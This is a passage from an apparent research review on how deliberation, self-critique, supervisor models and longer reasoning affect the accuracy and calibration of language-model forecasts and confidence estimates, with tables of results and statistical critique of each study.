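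The tournament provides some evidence on averaging. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The bots did not respond to each other's arguments. Adding weaker bots undid the gain, and the team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

### Three models that read one another's reasons

Schneider and Schramm tested whether exchanging rationales improves on combining independent forecasts. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. In each group of three models, either every model had all the background facts for a question or each had a different third of them. In the second round, they told each model to say which of the others' arguments it found convincing, and not to feel obliged to change its forecast. The table shows the log loss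 of the group's median forecast.

| Group | Background facts | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

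Only the first change is statistically significant. It corresponds to an improvement in Brier score from 0.162 to 0.153. Schneider and Schramm didn't adjust for having run four tests. If deliberation had no effect, at least one of four independent tests would still give a p-value of 0.017 or lower about 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

The difference between groups of different models and groups of copies is about as well supported as the improvement itself. When all models had the same facts, the two kinds of group differed by 0.040, roughly 2.5 times the standard error, assuming the two results are independent. But Gemini accounts for nearly 90% of the worsening among copies. Its log loss rose by 0.052 on the 68 questions it answered, while GPT-5 and Claude hardly changed, so the problem may be with Gemini rather than with copies in general.

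The experiment had no group in which models reconsidered their forecasts alone. A model that was shown only its own first answer and asked to think again might have improved as much as one that read two other models' reasons. The copies offer some evidence against this, since they also had a second attempt and didn't improve. But they read other rationales too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a second attempt from the effect of other models' arguments.

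The other difficulty is the number of questions. The second row of the table shows a slightly larger improvement than the first, but the changes varied twice as much from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.237. The number of questions needed to detect an effect of that size is

questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)² = 7.84 × (0.237 / 0.022)² ≈ 910

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of crossing it if the effect is real. Schneider and Schramm had less than a quarter of the number needed. Even the comparison that reached significance, with its smaller standard deviation of 0.117, needed about 270. A non-significant result in an experiment this small is therefore poor evidence that deliberation doesn't work, and a significant one probably overstates the benefit.

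Calibration is even harder to measure, and Schneider and Schramm compared the calibration curves only by eye. If 202 forecasts are split evenly into ten bins, each bin has about 20, and an observed frequency of 70% in one bin has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Deliberation could therefore have improved or worsened calibration by five points without anyone noticing.

Schneider and Schramm expected groups whose facts were split among the models to gain the most, because each model would have something to tell the others. But the facts were of little use. Giving a model all of them before its first forecast lowered its log loss by at most 0.038, with a standard error of 0.039. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether models benefit from pooling what they know.

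### Exchanging arguments without numbers

Li and colleagues tested pooling more directly with a system called InfoDelphi. Their main test set, PolyGym, has 250 Polymarket questions that resolved between September and December 2025, with up to 20 documents for each. Three copies of the small model GPT-5.4 mini each read the half of the documents most relevant to the question, plus a private share of the rest. They forecast independently, then write arguments that must cite documents. Each copy receives the other two copies' arguments and the full text of any document they cite, but not their probabilities. The copies then forecast again, and the system averages the results.

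The table shows Li and colleagues' results from changing one part at a time. Forecasting 23.2%, the share of events that happened, for every event would have scored 0.1782.

| Evidence | What the copies exchanged | Brier score | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly private | Arguments | 0.1647 | 0.1575 |
| Partly private | Nothing | 0.1698 | 0.1596 |
| Partly private | Numbers | 0.1687 | 0.1585 |
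| Identical | Arguments and numbers | 0.1815 | 0.1650 |
| Identical | Arguments | 0.1649 | Not reported |

Exchanging arguments improved the score from 0.1698 to 0.1647, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and after recalibration it was only 0.002. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the arguments, because the copies made two forecasts per question when they exchanged arguments and one when they didn't. As in Schneider and Schramm's experiment, no copies reconsidered their forecasts without exchanging arguments.

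The copies did worst in the most familiar arrangement, where they all read the same documents and saw one another's arguments and probabilities. This arrangement scored 0.1815, worse than the constant forecast. After one exchange, the copies' disagreement fell by about three-quarters and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

Li and colleagues' PolyGym results don't establish their conclusion that private evidence is the main source of InfoDelphi's advantage. Hiding the probabilities was enough to lower the identical-evidence version's score to 0.1649, almost exactly the score with private evidence. Seeing the probabilities seems to have made the forecasts on these questions worse. A copy that can see two others at 70% has a reason to move towards 70% however good or bad their arguments are, much as Choi and colleagues' theorem assumes.

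Private evidence did matter on a second set, 231 questions from the FutureX benchmark that resolved in the first half of 2026. With hidden numbers and identical evidence, the copies scored 0.2426, significantly worse than the 0.2212 they scored with private evidence. A constant forecast would have scored 0.2290. Both changes therefore look worth making, but which matters more depends on the questions.

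### How much a fixed formula recovers

The last column of the table shows the effect of a formula that pulls every forecast towards 30%:

recalibrated forecast = 0.30 + w × (forecast − 0.30)

The weight w is 0.5 for forecasts above 30% and 0.8 for those below. One of the PolyGym questions asked whether Starbucks would say "Comparable Sales" on an earnings call. The copies' average forecast was 94%, so the formula gives 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.30) = 0.62. Starbucks didn't say the phrase, so the adjustment reduced the squared error from 0.88 to 0.38. If Starbucks had said it, the adjustment would have increased the error from 0.004 to 0.14. The adjustment helps overall only if the forecaster is often wrong when it forecasts 94%, as this one was.

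The formula improved the identical-evidence version's score from 0.1815 to 0.1650, as much as hiding the copies' numbers did, without any new reasoning. Li and colleagues chose its three constants by comparing forecasts with outcomes on the same 250 questions, so the PolyGym figures somewhat overstate its benefit. But they then applied it unchanged to FutureX, where it improved InfoDelphi from 0.2212 to 0.2006 and the identical-evidence version from 0.2433 to 0.2064.

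Once both versions used the formula, the difference between them was no longer significant on either set of questions. Much of the apparent advantage in reasoning was better calibration, which a formula could also provide.

A difference in discrimination may remain. Li and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. This was 71.1% with identical evidence and visible numbers, 74.4% with private evidence and no exchange, and 75.7% with private evidence and arguments. Recalibration can't change these figures. If the increase from 74.4% to 75.7% is real, it is the part of InfoDelphi's improvement that best fits the exposure hypothesis.

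InfoDelphi's copies were also weak forecasters by the standards of late 2026. None of the nine other methods that Li and colleagues ran with GPT-5.4 mini beat a constant forecast on either set. Any benefit the copies got from criticism may not carry over to a forecaster as good as a superforecaster.

### Mistakes that arguments caught and missed

The transcripts show whether anyone discovered an error, which average scores do not. One PolyGym question asked whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by 30 November 2025. The two had met in Alaska on 15 August, before the question opened, so only another meeting would count, and none took place. Two copies took news of the Alaska summit as nearly settling the question and forecast 97%. The third had private documents describing the summit as over, and forecast 3%. After the exchange, the first two checked the dates in the cited documents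 and lowered their forecasts to 7% and 8%.

This is close to an ideal case for critics. The copies shared an unstated assumption that the summit counted, and someone with different documents exposed it. A vote would have produced the wrong answer, two to one.

Another question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" during a television appearance. Two copies forecast 68% and 72% because she had used the word in a recent interview. The third forecast 22%, reasoning that any particular word is unlikely to come up in a short appearance. The other two accepted this argument and lowered their forecasts to below 30%. Carpenter didn't say the word. In the version where all three copies had the same evidence, they all relied on the interview, and the group's forecast was 68%.

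In a third case, one copy gave a 62% chance that Elon Musk would post at least 500 times in a week, because a study had counted more than 100 "interactions" a day. The other two pointed out that this figure included replies and reposts, and the first copy dropped to 18%. But the other two, which had been right from the start, moved the wrong way, from 12% to 18% and from 8% to 31%. The average improved only from 27% to 22%.

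Exchanging arguments can't give the copies a fact that none of them has. When they forecast whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would be traded, none of their documents mentioned a possible trade. They initially put the probability at 18%, 18% and 27%, agreed with one another, and lowered it to 12%, 14% and 14%. Phillips was traded. The revisions weren't unreasonable given what the copies had read, although they look like belief entrenchment.

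The Starbucks forecast failed for a more avoidable reason. The company's documents used the phrase "Comparable Store Sales", which didn't count under the question's rules. The three copies of the model had different documents but made the same misreading, and their forecasts barely moved after the exchange, so in this case three copies were no better than one. A critic told to compare the wording of the question with that of the evidence might have caught the mistake.

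These examples also show that a few questions can account for much of the benefit. In the Trump–Putin case, the average forecast fell from 66% to 6%, which cut the squared error by 0.43. Averaged over 250 questions, that is an improvement of 0.0017, a third of the exchange's total improvement of 0.0051. Together with the Carpenter question, it accounts for about half. This assumes that the copies started from the same forecasts in the version without an exchange. On the other 248 questions, the gains and losses must have been small or have largely cancelled out.

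If critics help mostly by catching an occasional serious mistake, averages over a few hundred questions will be a noisy way to evaluate them. It would be more informative to count the mistakes by collecting the errors a critic claims to have found, checking each one against the documents, and seeing how the forecast moved afterwards. Li and colleagues describe only a handful of cases, which they chose themselves, so their paper doesn't show how often an exchange corrects an error and how often it introduces one.

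### Supervisors that read every forecast

In a simpler arrangement, one model reads several independent forecasts and makes the final decision. Li and colleagues tested two versions of this with GPT-5.4 mini. The first was their reconstruction of AIA Forecaster, a system from Alur and colleagues in which a supervisor looks for disagreements among ten forecasts. The system used the supervisor's forecast if the supervisor reported high confidence, and the average otherwise. In the second version, three copies of the model each gave a forecast with a rationale, and a fourth copy read these and combined the forecasts.

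| Method | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five forecasts | 0.1965 | 0.2713 |
| Median of five forecasts | 0.1992 | 0.2888 |
| Supervisor with ten forecasts | 0.1897 | 0.2764 |
| Fourth copy with three forecasts | 0.1905 | 0.2944 |
| Constant forecast | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

On PolyGym, the two methods with a reader did slightly better than plain averages. On FutureX, the results were mixed, and the fourth copy produced the worst score in the table. The methods differed in their instructions and in how many forecasts they used, so small differences between their scores mean little. Recalibration helped far more than the choice of method, improving the supervisor's scores to 0.1651 and 0.2223.

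Li and colleagues' supervisor had only the same fixed documents as the forecasters, so it couldn't run the new searches that seem to have made Alur and colleagues' supervisor useful. A fairer comparison would give the forecasters the same number of extra searches as the supervisor. Without that comparison, a supervisor that searches could be succeeding only because of the searches, with its criticism doing no more than identifying what to look up. That might still be useful, but it isn't the same as improving judgment.

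### One model criticising its own forecast

In the simplest setup, the forecaster acts as its own critic. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 sets of instructions on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. They used four models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the models no news articles. The plain instructions asked only for a probability, and the others added to these. A negative change in the table means a better Brier score than with the plain instructions.

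| Added instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.4 points |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Explain, look for errors, then revise | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Imagine that the event did and didn't happen, and explain each | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Update a starting probability fact by fact, using Bayes' rule | +0.030 | 19.9 |
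| Propose five answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant in the main analysis, and both were for the worse. Self-critique, simulated debate and imagining both outcomes (often called a premortem) made almost no difference.

The most informative comparison is between the self-critique and step-by-step instructions, because both asked the model to explain its reasoning at each stage and self-critique added a search for errors. Adding that search brought no visible benefit. The score was 0.007 worse with it, a difference well within the range of chance.

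However, the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out a modest benefit. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.0055, so the true effect of self-critique relative to the plain instructions could be anything from an improvement of roughly 0.015 to a worsening of 0.007. That range includes the improvement of 0.009 that Schneider and Schramm found with three different models.

The two harmful instructions show how elaborate reasoning can make a forecast worse. More extreme forecasts improve the Brier score only if they are extreme in the right direction. If the extra spread has nothing to do with the outcomes, the score worsens by the increase in the variance of the forecasts. The standard deviation was 0.185 with the plain instructions and 0.250 with the Bayesian ones, so random extra spread would cost

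0.250² − 0.185² = 0.028

The forecasts actually worsened by 0.030. The models appeared to update on evidence and their forecasts became more confident, but the added confidence seems to have contained almost no information. For the instruction to propose five answers, the same calculation gives a decline of only 0.016, about half the actual decline, so those forecasts probably also became worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

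Step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts more extreme. By the same calculation, this should have worsened the score by 0.015, but the score improved by 0.011. More extreme forecasts can therefore be justified when they follow long reasoning, but nobody can tell from the reasoning alone whether they are. This is a problem for anyone who judges an AI forecast by how thorough its rationale looks, because the Bayesian instructions called for the most methodical-sounding rationales.

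In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer sets of instructions and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the instructions significantly improved the score in the main analysis. One set, written by human superforecasters, had the model reconsider its odds under two or three hypothetical conditions and worsened the score by 0.023.

### Does reasoning drift towards the first answer?

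The Martingale Score, devised by He and colleagues, measures whether a forecaster's revisions can be predicted from its initial forecast, which they shouldn't be. The researchers applied it to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They ran each model under three sets of instructions, making 18 set-ups. The models either reasoned step by step or debated, with two copies of the same model arguing opposite sides.

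The probabilities came from a separate model, not the forecasters. This model read the forecasters' reasoning one step at a time and gave a probability after each step. The scores therefore measure how the reasoning affects a reader, and only indirectly what the forecasters believed.

Step-by-step reasoning showed significant entrenchment in 15 of the 18 set-ups, with an average slope of 0.037 per step. If each step moves a forecast 3.7% further from 50%, a forecast that starts at 70% reaches about 79% after ten steps without any new evidence.

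Debate showed no significant entrenchment in any of the 18 forecasting set-ups, and the average slope was slightly negative, at −0.010. But the debate estimates are much less precise than those for step-by-step reasoning. For DeepSeek R1, a slope of 0.056 in debate wasn't significant, while a slope of 0.012 in step-by-step reasoning was, so the standard error in debate must have been at least four times as large. In any one set-up, debate could have had as much entrenchment as step-by-step reasoning without the test detecting it. The evidence that debate reduces entrenchment comes mainly from the pattern across set-ups, and He and colleagues' pooled analysis supports that conclusion.

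Debate did not help in this way when the task was to predict from the reviews whether a conference had accepted a paper. On that task, 11 of the 18 debate set-ups showed significant entrenchment. Some of this may be harmless, since a reader who starts out unsure should become more certain after seeing the reviews. He and colleagues also found no relation between entrenchment and worse Brier scores on this task.

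On the forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, and a slope of about 0.04 corresponded to forecasts no better than a constant 50%. Yet the reasoning tended to move the reader very slightly towards the truth. Entrenchment and improvement can occur together, for example if a model has good reasons for its initial view but then gives them too much weight.

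Telling the model to be critical of its own opinion had a modest effect. The average slope for step-by-step forecasting was 0.062 when the instructions said to argue only for the existing belief, 0.031 with no special instructions and 0.018 with an instruction to consider being wrong. Across all tasks, however, the difference between the last two was small and not statistically significant. Like the self-critique prompt, this instruction seems to have less effect than giving the model an opponent.

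### Answers that leak into the test

All of these experiments except the live tournaments asked models about events that had already happened. This is quick and cheap, but a model may have seen the answer. Li and colleagues discuss *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), in which Daniel Paleka and colleagues identify several ways this can happen. The model may remember the event from its training, a document may carry the wrong date, the choice of questions can give the outcome away, and a search may turn up forecasts that people made with more information. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by El Lahib and colleagues, who found that search engines often return material from after the user's date limit, and that this makes forecasts look more accurate.

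Leaked outcomes could inflate the measured benefit of exchanging arguments. Suppose one of three forecasters receives an article that reveals the outcome. Without an exchange, only that forecaster can improve its forecast, but if it cites the article to the others, all three can improve. This gain would look like a benefit of deliberation, but it would vanish on questions about the future. Private evidence makes this more likely, because forecasters more often have something to tell each other.

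Li and colleagues took unusual care to keep answers from leaking into the search results. They excluded everything from the day a question resolved, banned searches that asked for the outcome, rejected documents containing later dates and had a second model look for hints. They acknowledge that the order of search results may still reflect what mattered later. But the other methods' poor scores suggest that leakage was limited, since forecasters with many leaked answers should easily beat a constant forecast.

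Schneider and Schramm's study carried a different risk, which was that the models could have borrowed human judgment, because their background facts came from comments by people forecasting the same questions. The facts didn't measurably improve the models' first forecasts, which suggests that the models gained little useful judgment from them.

A live tournament avoids most of these problems, because the bots must forecast before the events happen and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from them. A developer could enter the same bot twice, once with a critic and once with an equal number of extra independent forecasts. The spring tournament scored 297 questions, so a fair test would take about three seasons if critics change log loss by about as much, and with as much variation, as deliberation did in Schneider and Schramm's split-facts groups.

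## Tests of model confidence on questions with known answers

When a model answers arithmetic or trivia questions and gives the probability that each answer is right, researchers can score it without waiting for events. They can mark thousands of answers at once, then repeat the experiment with one part changed. With 1,000 questions spread evenly over ten confidence bins, the standard error in a bin near 70% is about 4.6 percentage points, less than half of what it was in Schneider and Schramm's forecasting experiment.

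Luck plays no part in these tests, because a sum has one answer and anyone who works carefully enough can be sure of it. The results may therefore not carry over to forecasting. A model that has checked its arithmetic is right to move towards 100%, but a forecaster who has checked every available fact about a ceasefire may still have good reason to put its chance of holding at 60%. A critic also can't check in advance whether the ceasefire will hold, as it could check a sum by redoing it.

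Calibration error on these tests can also fall without any change in confidence. A model that assigns 98% confidence to every answer is overconfident by 48 percentage points if half its answers are right, and by 28 if 70% are right. Critics often change a model's answers, so its calibration score may improve only because more answers are right.

### Explaining at greater length

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and many let the user choose how much they write. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these models from late 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on five sets of questions. The models often gave wrong answers with more than 85% confidence. They became more overconfident as they reasoned longer, especially on the questions they got wrong.

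A model can become more confident in its wrong answers without becoming less calibrated. Suppose extra reasoning raises both a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy and its confidence in every answer from 70% to 90%. The model is now 20 points more confident in the answers it still gets wrong, but it is still perfectly calibrated. Calibration suffers when confidence rises faster than accuracy, which is the overall pattern Mei and colleagues describe.

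Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different test in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. The United Nations climate panel labels many statements in its reports with the authors' confidence, such as "medium" or "very high". The researchers removed the labels and asked models to guess them. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% of 300 labels correctly, compared with 36.2% for people who weren't climate experts. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget grew, its accuracy stopped improving and then fell, and it increasingly overstated the experts' confidence.

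The models never stated how likely their own guesses were to be right, so the results don't measure calibration in the usual sense. A model could place every statement one level too high and still estimate correctly how often it was wrong. The results are better evidence that long reasoning makes models rate scientific claims as more certain than that it makes them overconfident in their own answers.

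In more recent models, additional reasoning has shown no clear effect on calibration in either direction. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models also gave a range for each estimate that was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. More reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but no more likely to contain the true value.

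The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, while the smaller Claude Haiku's did so only 9.5% of the time. Some of the overconfidence may come from asking for ranges, since Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that people also make them too narrow. The levels of reasoning are also hard to compare because some models answered fewer questions at the lowest level. At that level, DeepSeek's model ran out of its reasoning budget and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions.

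Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence by recalibrating the models' ranges. They used 30% of the answers to work out how much wider each model's ranges needed to be, then widened its ranges for the other 70% by that factor. Most models' ranges then contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

Other researchers have found that reasoning improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with counterparts not trained to reason. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as the reasoning went on. It got worse when the researchers removed passages in which the models tried another approach or went back on an earlier step.

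These findings may differ because Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that reason with models that don't, while the less favourable studies gave the same model more time to reason. Some reasoning could be better than none even if a great deal is worse, and Lacombe and colleagues report that extra reasoning starts to hurt beyond a modest budget.

The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. A model answering a trivia question may think of a second plausible answer, which gives it a reason for doubt. A model judging how sure scientists are of a climate statement may only produce more arguments for the statement, with no sign that it has become overconfident. This would fit Koriat and colleagues' finding that people became better calibrated after writing an objection, but not after writing a supporting reason. However, no study here varied question type and reasoning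 content separately, so this explanation is untested.

A good explanation after the event doesn't show good calibration either. In Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models matched three handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, but its average confidence was 88%. Once it learned the true ages, it often explained fluently which stereotype had misled it. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 94% accuracy and 67% confidence. Three short texts can't establish how well calibrated either model is in general, but the result shows that newer models aren't always overconfident.

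### When a model criticises its own answer

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, had four models critique their own confidence up to five times on six sets of questions. Each time, they told the models to re-examine the question and their reasoning, look for ambiguities and gaps, and then revise both the answer and the confidence. Accuracy didn't noticeably improve. On factual questions, average calibration got worse, and so did the models' ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Both improved slightly in mathematics.

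A Llama model became less confident over the rounds on every test shown, while a Qwen model became more confident. Anyone who knew which model was answering could therefore predict the direction of the change, which the martingale property rules out for a rational forecaster. If the critiques had mainly identified real mistakes, the direction should have depended more on the question.

Zong and colleagues then had a small model answer 2,000 questions and state its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o saw the correct solutions and wrote critiques explaining whether the confidence in each answer was too high or too low. The researchers trained the small model to produce these critiques from its own answers, then tested it on new questions without giving it the solutions. The table shows expected calibration error for Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the most complete comparison of the two approaches.

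| | Single facts | Facts that need combining | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.195 | 0.226 | 0.609 |
| After self-critique | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.610 |
| Trained to state 80% when right and 20% when wrong | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.611 |
| Trained on critiques | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.588 |

Training on written critiques did not help on questions about single facts, but it did help on questions that required combining facts. Training only on which answers had been right produced about 70% of that improvement.

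Even this improvement may come mostly from better accuracy. The model trained on critiques answered 69.0% of these questions correctly, up from 65.1%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, the extra correct answers explain 3.9 points of the 4.7-point drop in its calibration error. It also got slightly better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, so the critiques may have improved its confidence estimates as well as its accuracy.

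Zong and colleagues emphasise that a trained model could become better calibrated than GPT-4o, its teacher. This was true in mathematics for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. When the model was asked about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell from 0.473 to 0.405, compared with 0.521 for GPT-4o. But it was already better calibrated than GPT-4o before it received any critiques. It must also have been underconfident about many answers at the start, because it got 62.5% of them right and overconfidence alone could have produced an error of at most 0.375.

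As a critic, GPT-4o had the advantage of knowing the solution, so it could see that a student was 90% confident in a wrong answer without needing good judgment about its own answers. A critic of a live forecast has no solution to check against, although developers can use resolved questions to train a forecaster.

Self-critique can improve one model's calibration and worsen another's, even when the model can change only its confidence and not its answers. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a second stage whose only task was to judge how likely the answer was to be right. They tried three versions of the instructions. The first was neutral, the second asked for flaws, and the third asked for flaws but hid the original confidence. More critical instructions improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

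### Confidence in one's own answers

Another problem with self-critique is that the model sees the answer as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this affects the model's confidence. They showed six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with proposed answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The answer appeared, in the same wording, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message.

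The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the word "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from a verbal scale. The difference varied a lot between models. With stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

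The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so most were answers the model would not have given. Placing an answer in the model's reply was enough to raise the model's confidence in it, even when the answer was wrong.

Attributing the proposed answer to the user reduced calibration error by an average of 0.10 to 0.26. This fix requires no extra resources, but the test probably overstates its benefit. Three of every four proposed answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved calibration. The benefit could be smaller with a model's actual answers, most of which may be right.

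The result still matters for how to set up a critic. When a model reviews its forecast later in the same conversation, the forecast appears as the model's own work. The developer could instead present it in a new conversation as someone else's. Trouche and colleagues used a similar method with people, who often rejected their own arguments when they thought someone else had made them.

Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Before this training, Qwen3 30B had a calibration error of 0.040 on multiple-choice questions, based on the probabilities it gave each option. After the training, the error was 0.137 in the usual chat format. Across the six models, the training added an average of 13 points to the error, and the chat format added almost three more.

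Seeing its own earlier answer can make a model more confident in it, while contradiction can lower its confidence too much. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3, answer two-option questions, read advice from another model and then decide again. The models were more confident in their first answer, and less willing to change it, when they could see it than when the researchers hid it. But they gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with them, and much more than they gave to advice that agreed.

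These two biases could partly cancel out. Overreacting to disagreement could improve an overconfident model's calibration even if the critic exposes no error, as asking "are you sure?" can. But it would worsen the calibration of a model that was already well calibrated.

### Challenges from other models

*Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces Collaborative Calibration, one of the first systems meant to calibrate models through discussion. Models with different skills answer the question, some by writing a program and others by searching for facts. Six copies of GPT-3.5 then each defend one of these answers, divided in proportion to how many of the first models gave each answer. Each copy argues for its answer and rates the other arguments, using a search tool to check doubtful claims. It then reads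 one argument for its answer and one against, and revises both its answer and its confidence. The system takes the majority's answer as final.

The table compares this with a simpler method that takes six answers from GPT-3.5 and combines their stated confidence with how often they agree. Lower is better for both measures.

| Questions | Calibration error, no discussion | Calibration error, discussion | Brier score, no discussion | Brier score, discussion |
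|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.657 | 0.086 | 0.620 | 0.213 |
| Dates | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.162 | 0.130 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| Science | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 0.129 |
| Business ethics | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| Trivia | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The discussion method had lower calibration error on five of the six question sets but a worse Brier score on four. On the science questions, its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but its probabilities were worse overall. By Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, the system must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, or its accuracy must have moved closer to 50%. Someone deciding which answers to trust would have done better with the method without discussion.

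The large gain in arithmetic probably has little to do with argument. The models in Collaborative Calibration could write programs to do the sums. A method without discussion had a calibration error of 0.093 on the same problems, almost as low as Collaborative Calibration's 0.086. Yang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't separate the effects of tools, different starting answers and discussion.

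In *Refine and Align*, Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2025) adapted the system to questions about images as AlignVQA. Four small models answered first, and then copies of one of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, argued about the answers. Pandey and colleagues report that one round of argument reduced calibration error from 0.375 to 0.146 on yes-or-no questions about medical scans.

The 0.375 is the error of Gemma 3, the worst calibrated of the four models. Phi-4 had an error of 0.134 when it answered alone, so discussion between its copies was slightly worse calibrated than the model alone, although it was more accurate (65.7% against 58.0%). On a set of science questions, however, the discussion had an error of 0.270, lower than that of any of the four models alone, which ranged from 0.302 to 0.574.

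Recalibration reduced error much more than discussion did on the medical scan questions, but less on the science questions. A formula fitted to separate questions cut the system's error on the scan questions from 0.146 to 0.041. On the science questions, the only formula Pandey and colleagues could apply reduced the error from 0.270 to 0.268. They also trained the individual models to be better calibrated, after which Gemma's error on the science questions was 0.058 without discussion and the whole system's was 0.055, so there was little error left for discussion to correct.

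### High confidence and the wrong answer

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested a form of deliberation they call "debate", in which ten copies of a small model solved problems over three rounds. In the second and third rounds, each copy saw the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine. On arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, copies of Ministral-3-8B ended with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 14.4%.

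Discussion hardly changed Ministral's confidence. The experiment also had copies reconsider their answers alone for the same number of rounds, a comparison missing from the forecasting experiments with several models, and those copies were 97.9% confident and 37.3% accurate. Discussion did lead copies to give up right answers, which they abandoned 70% of the time after seeing the others' work.

Discussion also did not always increase overconfidence. The table gives the results for all three models on the arithmetic problems and on difficult multiple-choice questions. The last two columns show how much more confident the copies were in right answers than in wrong ones. All figures are in percentage points.

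| | Overconfidence, alone | Overconfidence, group | Extra confidence when right, alone | Extra confidence when right, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen | 43.7 | 41.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Arithmetic, Ministral | 60.6 | 83.7 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 56.0 | 52.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 31.3 | 35.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Multiple choice, Ministral | 34.7 | 39.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
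| Multiple choice, Llama | 43.4 | 40.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Overconfidence was higher with discussion in three cases and lower in three. In every case, confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right, and recalibration can't fix that.

These models were a poor choice for studying how confidence changes. Before any discussion, between 78.5% and 95.6% of their confidence scores were exactly 100, so the scores had little room to rise. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that the models' initial confidence was almost unrelated to whether their answers were right. Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect deliberation to help in that situation.

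Another control suggests that some of the damage did not come from persuasion. Copies of the model saw reasoning about unrelated problems instead of the problem they were solving. Ministral's arithmetic accuracy was 25.3%, compared with 37.3% when it worked alone, so extra text was enough to disrupt it. Relevant arguments did more harm, and Qwen groups also got more of the arithmetic right by majority vote when they saw irrelevant reasoning (63.2%) than when they saw relevant reasoning (58.8%).

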